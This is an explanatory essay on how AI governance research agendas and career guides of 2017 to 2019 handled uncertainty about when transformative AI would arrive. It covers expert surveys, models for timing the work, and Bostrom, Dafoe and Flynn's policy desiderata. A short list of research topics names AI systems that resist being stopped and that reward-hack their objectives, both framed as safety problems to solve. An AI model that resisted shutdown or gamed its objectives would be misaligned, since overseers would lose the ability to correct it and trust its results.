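# How AI governance research agendas of 2017 to 2019 handled uncertainty about AI arrival dates

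## What was believed about arrival dates, and who was planning for them

AI governance is the set of norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of them. Between 2017 and 2019 a small group of scholars, many of them at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote the field's first research agendas and career guides and some of its first policy proposals. They were writing about AI far more capable than any that then existed, and they did not know when it would arrive. Some of the AI researchers they consulted thought it might take ten years, others a hundred. The date mattered a good deal to people who wanted to help and had to decide whether to start advising at once or first gain the knowledge and position to give good advice later.

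### The vocabulary

These authors usually called the AI they worried about transformative AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the Oxford group's research agenda, used the term for AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, deliberately set the threshold above the routine reorganisation of an industry but below a second industrial revolution, because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project at the time, had set a higher threshold in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016). He kept the term for AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger.

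Neither definition requires a machine that resembles a human mind. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads scientific papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments. It would qualify if it sped up science enough, even if it could do nothing else. High-level machine intelligence is a stricter term, requiring machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that terms like this focus most of the concern on human-like or very general systems.

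Timelines are beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. People often state them as a single year, which is misleading. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) observes that almost anyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean three to five years, when the forecaster may give real weight to both next year and 2050. A list of probabilities by date is better. Someone has short timelines if they think transformative AI is likely to arrive within about ten years, or likely enough to plan for.

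A predicted arrival date leaves open how quickly the world would change afterwards. Dafoe thought the great changes might come gradually over decades or all at once. He gave one reason they might be sudden in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Training an AI system takes vastly more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained the first general AI might then run ten million copies of it. Planners are therefore uncertain about the speed of change as well as the date, and an early arrival followed by thirty years of change may be easier to manage than a late one followed by two.

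### The 2016 survey

The Oxford group relied on a survey of arrival dates that Dafoe had helped to run. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The team left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Those who replied had on average 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations in a sample of those who did not. The team judged these differences small, which is a little generous, but they probably did not skew the results, since neither seniority nor citations predicted what a respondent said about dates.

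The team asked half the respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They gave the other half set numbers of years and asked for the probability at each. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of all the curves. A separate group estimated when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than a human worker. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), from the research group that led the survey, also reports the plain medians.

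| Milestone | Summary of the answers | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Mean of the curves | 9 years | 45 years |
| High-level machine intelligence | Median, asked for years | 15 years | 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | Mean of the curves | 20 years | 122 years |
| Full automation of labour | Median, asked for years | 50 years | 90 years |

The forecasts for the two milestones are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put it 77 years later on the mean curves. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance at twenty years was 10% for the tasks question and 0.01% for the jobs question. The jobs question followed a series about particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail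 salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through actual jobs seems to have made people far more cautious. Nobody knows which way of thinking produces better forecasts. Dafoe reported a chance of about 25% in twenty years, but he could have reported 10% if he had quoted the jobs question.

Forecasts also differed by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while for those who took it in North America the figure was 74 years. The gap between China and the United States was wider, at 28 years against 76. Yet more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

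The median respondent was sceptical that a sudden leap would follow the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. They gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that arrival, and a 50% chance within thirty. They gave a dramatic rise in the global rate of technological improvement, such as a tenfold one, a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty.

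Dafoe's agenda summarizes this as a chance of about 10% in the next decade and about 25% in the next two. He told Wiblin and Harris about 10% in ten years and about 30% in twenty-five. The two versions are consistent with each other and close to the mean curve. Grace and colleagues state no figure for twenty or twenty-five years, but a straight line between their 10% at nine years and 50% at forty-five passes through 22% at twenty years and 28% at twenty-five.

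A footnote in the agenda wrongly attributes these numbers to the "median respondent", who gave lower probabilities. Among respondents asked for a probability, the median answer was 1% at ten years and 10% at twenty. Among those asked for a year, the median answer put a 10% chance at fifteen years, which implies about 18% at twenty by the same straight-line estimate. The mean is higher in the early years because some respondents expected AI to arrive very soon, and their answers raise the mean more than the median.

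A second imprecision has the opposite effect. The survey question was about machines that beat humans at everything, but Dafoe applied the answers to AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power, which is easier to reach and so should come sooner. The safest reading is that experts gave early arrival a probability between a few percent and a quarter, depending on the question and how the answers were averaged, which was still high enough to plan for.

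In the same footnote, Dafoe warned that the survey's respondents had not been shown to be well calibrated and were not experts in forecasting or in the broad course of AI. He added that, speaking informally, more careful approaches gave a similar timeline. Grace and colleagues cited research in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation did, but replied that long-run technical progress has often been regular and that averaging many forecasts tends to help. The framing effects are the best argument against relying on the figures, because people whose answers move by a factor of a thousand with the wording of the question have hardly formed a belief.

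Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about earlier surveys, whose respondents he thought were answering off the cuff. He preferred long conversations with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He estimated a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI, by his own stricter definition, would arrive within twenty years, and described that view as moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of at least 1%.

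### The people and the money

According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study technologies that could fundamentally change the human condition. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers of advanced AI widely known. Dafoe, then at Yale, had long planned to turn to AI once he had tenure, and used to reassure friends that there was time because machines still played Go badly. DeepMind's program AlphaGo removed that reason for waiting in 2016, and he wrote to Bostrom. Ord, who worked at the institute, recalls not knowing what "AI governance" meant when he first met Dafoe around that time.

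An Oxford programme on AI governance began in 2017. In 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, which Dafoe founded and directed. He told Wiblin and Harris that "almost a dozen of us" were working on the problem. That count must include people with other posts, because GovAI's 2018 annual report lists five full-time researchers, 1.5 project manager posts and a network of visiting affiliates. This was still fast growth, as Wiblin had the impression that hardly anyone had been thinking about the question two years earlier.

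Most of the money came from a few funders. Open Philanthropy awarded the institute as a whole £13.3 million. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave the governance group $276,000, and the group shared in a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Leverhulme Trust also contributed. Beliefs about arrival dates directly influenced Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders. Karnofsky wrote that without his 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of its causes, but a lower priority.

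Much of the writing was for the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money or a career will do the most good. Dafoe says in his preface that he concentrates on extreme risks because he is addressing people who give priority to extreme stakes, and he names that community as an example. His team gave six talks at the community's conferences in 2018. Karnofsky had met his three technical advisers through the same circles, and cautioned that they were not a representative sample. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute had helped pay for the 2016 survey. Agreement about arrival dates among people this closely connected is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

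The Center for the Governance of AI also worked on nearer-term questions. By January 2019 it described itself as actively advising governments and industry leaders in addition to doing research.

### Expertise for later, or advice now

So few people worked on AI governance that time spent on one task left noticeably less for others. They could build capacity by training people, gaining positions and founding institutions, so that good advice would be possible later. Or they could tell a ministry or a company what to do now, based on what they already understood.

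Ord (2014), in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, had explained why the date matters to this choice. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe loses most of that effort if regulation turns out to matter more, or if mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this difficulty nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, and the more likely it is that specific work will be misdirected. Skills, political influence, money and recruits keep their value whatever form the danger takes, and recruits bring in more recruits. Based on an earlier survey, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. On that assumption, he thought, specific research done immediately could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction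 could be worth ten times as much.

All of that depends on AI being 25 to 35 years away. If it arrives in ten, a student who starts a doctorate and then works up through a government department may not be ready until after the main decisions have been made.

His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt built the counter-argument on exactly this uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from the fact that many people will have the chance to work on a danger that comes in fifty years, and only those at work today can do anything about one that comes soon. He assumes that for a problem of unknown difficulty the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort. One more unit of work is then worth less the more work the problem will receive in all. Write S for the case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and L for the case where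 it takes 20 to 70. The value of extra work on the one, relative to the other, is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* measures how relevant present work will turn out to be, and *r* is all the effort the problem will get before the solution falls due. Researchers at the institute supplied guesses, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is about 3.3. So early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, and an extra unit of direct work on it was still worth around three times as much.

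Cotton-Barratt then tried a model with the opposite bias, in which work on a problem attracts further work at a steady exponential rate. In this model, the ratio depends only on the probabilities and the amount of work already done on each case. It falls to 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which favours the later case by a factor of about 1.5. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

The inputs are rough. Each median comes from five to eight guesses by people at one institute, and the first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153 depending on whether every term takes its lowest or highest guess. They support only Cotton-Barratt's own modest conclusion that neither kind of work is more valuable than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that a field should probably include some of both. Ord accepted the point and added it to the end of his own essay.

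Neither of them was writing specifically about governance, but Dafoe reached a similar conclusion. To people who thought transformative AI was many decades off, he replied that a society should spread its policy effort over different risks, and that nobody could confidently rule this one out. He also argued that some problems needed thought at once, whatever the arrival date. Even without new ideas, the AI of 2017 could, given more data, sensors and computing power, bring mass unemployment, near-total surveillance, or satellites and undersea sensors good enough to find the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. On other problems, when Wiblin supposed that the world needed a social science of AI fast, Dafoe answered that "we don't know how quickly we need it", but that they should not dawdle. Spreading effort over different risks was harder to carry out with five full-time researchers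 than to recommend to a society, and each researcher still had to decide what to work on.

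## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn: advice on direction without a date

An official can ignore the uncertainty over arrival dates if the right policy for this year is the same whichever date is correct. The US government came close to this view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), a report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council's Committee on Technology judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those fears were justified.

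### The White House argument

The committee thought that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. John Holdren and Megan Smith, who signed the covering letter, thought it very unlikely within twenty years. Given that forecast, the committee argued that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with milder existing ones, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Presumably an agency that learns to check the software in a driverless car gains staff and methods it can later use on more capable systems.

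The committee had good reasons to distrust early dates. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most predicted general AI within the next twenty years. But this record of bad forecasts is also a reason to distrust confident late dates. The council cites a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040, which was only 24 years away. That is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" within twenty years.

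The claim that policy does not depend on the horizon therefore assumes a long one. A government that fears general AI and a government that doesn't can reasonably do much the same things for the next five years if it is fifty years away, but not if it is ten. In case it was wrong, the committee recommended that a subcommittee monitor milestones and report on them to senior officials. Researchers had suggested milestones such as a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, or a single method that worked on problems which had previously needed several. President Obama took a similar view in an interview quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by MIRI, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He thought that if general AI took three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and figure it out. Watching for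 milestones works only if they come well before general AI does.

Some people who worried much more about general AI accepted part of the argument. At the first of the White House workshops, computer scientist Oren Etzioni said there was ample time to deal with general AI later. The Future of Life Institute reported his view without agreeing, but added that some of the near-term issues under discussion would need solving for general AI too.

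Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, offered a counterexample. The council wanted transparency from federally funded state and local AI systems that made important decisions about individuals. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful ones, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such monitoring makes more sense for machines that will outthink their owners than for a technology comparable to the mobile phone. In the 2017 career guide *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage recommended the White House report but called its claim about time horizons worth critically evaluating.

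### The vector field method

Bostrom and Dafoe were meanwhile taking the opposite approach in a paper with Carrick Flynn, a colleague in the Oxford governance programme. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence is coming and ask what people should then want from policy. They wrote a first version in 2016 and version 4.3 in 2018, and Oxford University Press published the paper in a collection in 2020. They list the White House report among their references but do not discuss it.

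Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn define superintelligence as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. In their scenario, cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and early versions may quickly build better ones.

People who disagree about politics will disagree about how to govern such a world. A philosopher could argue for one moral theory, or assume one and work out what follows. Bostrom and colleagues do neither. They take the reader's present views as given and ask how those views should change. Let *X* be the emphasis that someone now thinks states should give to a goal, such as economic equality. Let *Y* be some circumstance peculiar to a world with superintelligent AI. The method looks for a fairly simple function

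$$X \longmapsto f_Y(X)$$

where $f_Y(X)$ is the emphasis the same person should want states to give that goal when *Y* holds. The function might just add something to *X*, so that a socialist and a libertarian start in different places and move the same way. It might also change what the goal means, if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others begin to. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions and the arrows are recommended changes.

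The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if every ideology had to respond in its own way, *f* would be just a lookup table. They also leave out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, superintelligence might give two rivals more reason to attack each other, but neither would want a policy of more attacks by both sides.

Their argument about population shows how they infer a direction for policy from a particular circumstance. In developed countries, people are free to have as many children as they can, and the state supports children whose parents fail to. Digital minds could copy themselves very fast, and a state that promised to support every copy would soon run out of money. People therefore have reason to accept more control over the creation of digital minds than they would accept over human families, whether they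 care about reproductive freedom deeply or only a little.

Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, in this way.

| Heading | Desideratum | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
| | AI safety | Methods that make AI behave as intended, and conditions in which builders use them |
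| | Conditional stabilization | Drastic measures in time, if nothing less would prevent catastrophe |
| | Non-turbulence | Political systems that stay stable through rapid change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Some share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk |
| | Epsilon-magnanimity | Satisfying many different values once this costs a minute fraction of resources |
| | Continuity | Order, without needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
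| Population | Mind crime prevention | Little or no mistreatment of sentient digital minds |
| | Population policy | Coordinated and far-sighted choices about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can think afresh and understand the technology |
| | Speed and decisiveness | Quick decisions with global effect, or the means to slow AI down |
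| | Adaptability | Rules and norms that can change to fit new circumstances |

### What the paper assumes about dates

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's argument depends on superintelligence arriving "this century", which they treat as an assumption. The abstract of the first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, stated that superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the next decades or century. By 2018 they declined to argue that this was plausible and invited doubters to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. A footnote cites the 2016 survey and an earlier one, and gives a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years, but none of the desiderata depends on these figures. Speaking for himself in a 2017 talk, Dafoe was less reserved. He expected superhuman AI in strategically relevant domains within several decades,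 and mentioned that some experts thought it would take two.

Several of the desiderata would be much the same whether advanced AI arrived in ten years or eighty. For example, mistreating a sentient digital mind would be as bad in 2098 as in 2028. The date matters a good deal for other desiderata, but Bostrom and colleagues mostly don't explain how.

Expeditious progress combines two aims. The first, which a patient person can wait for, is that civilisation should eventually reach safe superintelligence and use the enormous resources this would open up, including perhaps 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. The second is that progress should come soon enough to benefit people now alive. Bostrom and colleagues think technology capable of ending biological ageing might follow soon after superintelligence, so people who care a lot about their own survival may want AI to arrive before they die. They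 add that people who heavily discount their later years might prefer to postpone the risk until they are close to death.

A self-interested person has more reason to want haste when superintelligence is far off than when it is close. Someone who was forty in 2018 will probably live to see it if it is ten years away, and will lose little if developers spend a few extra years on safety. If it is eighty years away, that person will almost certainly die first unless somebody speeds it up. Someone who cares mainly about later generations has little reason to hurry in either case.

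Conditional stabilization is more drastic. Superintelligence might help someone invent a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity, or developers might neglect safety as they race to be first. Bostrom and colleagues want somebody to be able to take extreme measures in time if nothing less would prevent catastrophe. Their examples are intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

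The condition could hold in any year, but the ability to respond has to exist beforehand. Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to get it. Governments could gradually improve their existing institutions, or AI could develop along a path that gives one actor enough of an advantage to impose order if necessary. They add that sound international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to design and put in place. The gradual route is therefore available if eighty years remain, but it may be too slow if only ten do, which would leave the route that most people would find more frightening. That second route also conflicts with continuity, since automated surveillance, they warn, could let a regime survive without support from elites or the public. They do not say which desideratum should take priority.

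The need for speed and decisiveness depends more on how fast things change once advanced AI exists than on when it arrives. If world-changing events unfold in months, a treaty that takes years to negotiate and ratify will come too late. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want the ability to change constitutions quickly and to impose global arrangements much faster than treaties allow. They would also accept the ability to slow AI down until ordinary processes can keep up. A short horizon favours slowing AI down, since ten years is not long to build a new kind of world government. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, proposed a version of the slowing option with a date, delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

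The case for speed is weaker if the fast change never comes. Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the White House report, argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the human population's growth rate had risen over the long run from 0.001% a year to 1%. Christiano's argument is stronger, though past acceleration is only weak evidence of more to come. Thorstad (2024) objects more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. If he is right, governments could rely on slower procedures even if AI arrived early.

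### The example of research funding

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and, by a preliminary estimate, $1.2 billion in 2016. The White House argued for spending more on economic grounds that don't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous. A firm that does basic research pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so firms do too little of it. The council cited estimates that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth. It recommended a steady increase for AI, with an emphasis on basic and long-term work.

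An official who accepts that case and applies the vector field method to the budget has a reason to spend more, because the ceiling on growth is very high. The risk of destruction is a reason to spend a larger share on safety, since Bostrom and colleagues would judge any policy partly by how much good safety work it produces. The danger of a race is a reason not to fund work that mainly helps one developer overtake another. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that AI research may need different norms from most basic science, where curiosity and openness are the highest values. People judging AI research may have to consider how others will use the results. Total spending could therefore go up or down, but the mix of projects and the criteria for choosing them would change.

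Bostrom had already told the White House what some of those projects might be. In a response to its 2016 request for information, which MIRI reproduces, he named four "shovel ready" topics that he thought especially promising for long-term concerns:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a system on course when human feedback is scarce
- interruptibility, or removing its incentive to resist being stopped
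- reward hacking, or preventing it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways
- value learning, or inferring what people want when they do not always act rationally

An agency could have invited grant applications on these problems within months. The council's chapter on safety discusses two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, with the example of a cleaning robot. To that extent the committee was right that the same research serves near-term and long-term purposes. But its recommendation on research funding reserves no share for safety, and the right share surely depends on how likely and how close the danger is.

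AI's arrival date also affects the rest of the budget. Researchers told the White House that major advances in computer science had taken fifteen years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. Basic research with such a delay is a good way to prepare for AI that is eighty years away, but it would probably come too late if AI is ten years away.

### What an official could do with it

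Taken alone, the paper gives an official very little to do this year. A footnote offers a few suggestions that are nearly that immediate: policymakers could practise on existing global coordination problems, philanthropists could fund research on global governance, and international forums could discuss hypothetical crises. The argument about sharing wealth also makes an early agreement slightly urgent. Because nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, cautious actors would all gain from agreeing now to share some of the proceeds. Once a likely winner emerges, it will have less reason to agree.

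For most decisions, though, the official would need to know how far to move as well as in which direction, and the method gives only the direction. It also describes what would be desirable once *Y* holds, which was not the case in 2018 and might never be. To decide how much of the change to make immediately, the official would need a probability that superintelligence was coming, some idea of when, and an estimate of how long each measure took to prepare. Bostrom and colleagues leave out the date and provide no rule for combining these estimates.

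Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn acknowledge most of this. They call their list incomplete and leave concrete proposals to further research, which would have to fit them to the powers, resources and political constraints of particular actors. Dafoe's (2019) slides still listed turning long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions as a task.

There is little published criticism of the paper. The most direct is *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a sympathetic reader who spent six to eight hours on it. He found the recommendations reasonable but was unsure what the paper was for, or what proportion of the important desiderata it had captured. His best guess was that Bostrom, who was setting up a policy group under Dafoe, had written down the obvious policy implications of *Superintelligence* as a starting point. He found global surveillance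 terrible on the face of it and suspected that there were less sweeping options to consider first. He also thought that the sections on allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. This is a fair criticism if the paper aimed to identify what is special about AI, but it is also a reason to trust those sections more, since they would still apply even if the paper were wrong about much of the technology.

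Some later evidence supports the White House claim. *AI 2027* expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expected gradual change like that brought by electricity. In 2025 the two teams compared notes, and Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* records what they agreed on: research on alignment (making AI systems act on human values), independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They thought many such actions sensible "in any possible future world". These measures are fairly cheap and would be useful even if superintelligence never comes. The following year the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, proposed holding superintelligence back until 2040, a delay that would be hard to justify to anyone who expected AI to develop like electricity.

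## Two career guides of 2017: build expertise now, recommend later

Carrick Flynn, the third author of the paper on superintelligence policy, also did most of the recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute. He kept meeting talented people who wanted to work on AI governance but for whom the field had no work yet. Telling them which direction policy should move in was not much use if nobody knew when or how far to move it.

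Two guides published in 2017 suggested what such people could do. Miles Brundage, a researcher at the same institute, wrote one in June for 80,000 Hours, and Flynn posted a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September. Both advised most readers to build expertise first and recommend policies later. Neither committed to a date for transformative AI. Each commented on the other's draft, and Dafoe commented on both, so the guides were not two independent opinions.

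### Why Brundage thought the work was urgent

Brundage gives three reasons for urgency. Solutions may take a long time to implement. Some questions are easier to deal with while AI is still fairly weak, because fewer people have fixed opinions or interests to defend. And nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive or can rule out sudden advances.

Slow implementation is a reason to start now only because transformative AI might arrive before the work is finished. The point about fixed opinions depends less on the arrival date, because companies were already building businesses on AI in 2017 and would defend them whether transformative AI came early or late.

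The work Brundage considered urgent was mostly research. He sorted roles into research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. He thought analysing strategy and developing workable solutions probably had more long-term value than advocacy, because there were so few good proposals to advocate. Advocacy might become critical later if the preferred solution needed many parties to agree.

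Answers to some of his research questions would let people act when they saw a change in AI, without having to predict the year it would come. He asked what signs would show that AI systems were getting better than people at finding flaws in computer systems, and what signs of progress would make it appropriate to restrict cheap autonomous weapons. He also wanted principles for when an AI developer should publish its research and code. A company with such principles could commit to openness in 2017 without implying that it would still publish everything once its systems became dangerous.

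In an appendix to the guide, Nick Beckstead, a researcher and funder at Open Philanthropy, named three problems he wanted solved as soon as possible. He wanted to know how to deploy AI systems of very broad scope safely, and how companies and governments could realistically respond to the most plausible scenarios. He also wanted the best set of milestones on the way to transformative AI, with a probability of passing each one in the next 5, 10 and 15 years (by 2022, 2027 and 2032).

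A table like that would be more useful for planning a career than a single arrival date. A student who began a doctorate in 2017 could check it again in 2022. If AI had already passed several milestones listed with only a one-in-ten chance of being reached by then, the student would have good reason to cut the training short and look for a job.

Beckstead also suggested a much quicker form of preparation. He thought a self-directed person could reasonably spend 50 to 500 hours on one of these questions to test whether they could make progress on it. Even 500 hours is about three months of full-time work, so someone who expects AI soon would still have time for the test.

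### Near-term work as training

Brundage divided AI policy into short-term and long-term issues. Short-term issues are those societies already faced in 2017, such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms, small-scale job losses and increasingly automated surveillance. Long-term issues arise only when AI is far more advanced, or become much worse then, especially if progress is rapid. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work was about such highly capable systems.

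He admits that the division is "not very solid", since long-term issues could arise sooner than many people expected, and the most severe economic effects might take longer to appear than the safety problems. This is awkward for the guide's advice that many readers start on short-term questions and move to long-term ones once they have some standing, which makes sense only if the long-term issues don't arise before then.

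Brundage thought short-term research was less likely to have a large impact because it had already received more attention, but he considered it a useful or necessary step for many people. It would give them skills and credibility, and some of the same policy frameworks might apply to more powerful systems. They could also be surer that the problem was real and that they were doing some good. He also saw most state and local government jobs as places to gain experience, except in prominent places such as California, which might set an example for others.

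The White House had made a similar case for working on existing problems, but Brundage did not think such work was enough. He thought most decisions about narrow AI would not have very lasting consequences in themselves, so someone who spent a whole career on driverless cars would build expertise without ever using it on more consequential decisions.

He considered policy practice less urgent than research. He wrote that long-term policy practice would likely not become especially critical for years, and that by then people would know more about which organisations mattered. OpenAI, for example, was already important but had not existed two years earlier. He therefore suggested that people without clear credentials in long-term AI issues might spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience instead of trying to join the best possible organisation immediately.

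That is hard to reconcile with his point that solutions can take a long time to put into practice. If a measure takes ten years to carry out, people have to start ten years before they need the result. Presumably he would have replied that in 2017 there was still very little to carry out, which would be a reason to wait whether or not he believed AI was far off. But a reader who thought AI might arrive in ten years could not wait for many of them.

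Several of Brundage's practical tips would shorten the preparation. The pool of talent was small, so he thought people might rise very quickly. He told them to apply for key roles as soon as these opened, provided they had a fallback, and to position themselves to enter government during big shifts of power. He thought that to learn how policy is made, there was no substitute for working in or around a government or a company, because much of the relevant knowledge never gets into books. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, mentions his own experience at the US Department of Energy, OpenAI and two universities.

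Because experts' forecasts differed so much, he told readers to focus on the range of plausible scenarios rather than plan around a single forecast. He also advised them to keep in close touch with technical researchers and learn to assess AI trends critically themselves. His rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week. Readers who did so might notice if their training was taking too long.

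He was cautious about advocacy because it could do harm. Someone who persuades officials that machine intelligence could give them a strategic advantage over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, may make an arms race more likely. Poor analysis or sensational language could discredit the whole field. Both dangers exist whether AI is ten or eighty years away, although the field would have much longer to recover its reputation if AI is eighty years away.

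### Flynn's argument for waiting

In August 2017, Freitas-Groff (2017) set out similar doubts about early advocacy in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. One reason was that working on AI safety then was like working on climate change in 1900, and another was that it was at least plausible that regulation at that stage would do harm. He had reservations about holding back, because better coordination among the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons both seemed achievable already. The comparison with 1900 also assumes a wait of many decades, so 1900 was the wrong year to choose if transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

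Flynn made the more systematic case. He had joined the institute about two years earlier as an office manager on a three-week contract, and was now project manager of its AI strategy programme. His Brookings biography, *Carrick Flynn*, describes him as the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He stressed that the essay gave his personal views and that he might be wrong. The forum page is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

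Flynn used "AI strategy" for the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. "Policy implementation" was his term for all the practical work of getting measures adopted, from lobbying and communications to the allocation of funds. He connected them roughly as follows:

1. The main strategic questions are tangled and poorly defined, and very few people can make progress on them.
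2. Until those people do, nobody can tell which policies would help.
3. A mistaken policy is hard to reverse.
4. Most implementation should therefore wait, apart from a few recommendations that seem good in almost any case.
5. Once the strategy is clear, there may be a great deal to do in very little time, so people should already have the skills and the positions to do it.

Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for the work that the first step calls for. The forum's later entry on *Disentanglement research* defines it as research in an area where the core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined. His examples included how to reduce the dangers of an arms race, how open AI research should be, and whether one actor or several would control advanced AI. He thought that few people could do this work and that past success was the only good sign of the ability, and he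 said he had tried and failed himself. His best advice on method was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

Ben Garfinkel, who read a draft, offered a clearer example, the question of what the plausible scenarios for AI development look like and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly present-day systems to ones more capable than humans at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought an outcome unlike either extreme was more likely. A good taxonomy of scenarios would let people say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C, but he thought AI strategy had not reached that stage.

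A reader asked which existing disciplines were most similar. Flynn, posting as carrickflynn, named very good analytic philosophy, with Bostrom's work as the model. He also mentioned Thomas Schelling's work on international relations and nuclear security, and Ronald Coase's work in economics.

He listed policy questions that he thought were still open, to show how little anyone could yet recommend. They included whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, and whether there should be strict liability for accidents, which would make someone liable even if they had not been careless. He also asked whether the government should spend more on AI research. The White House had said a year earlier that it should.

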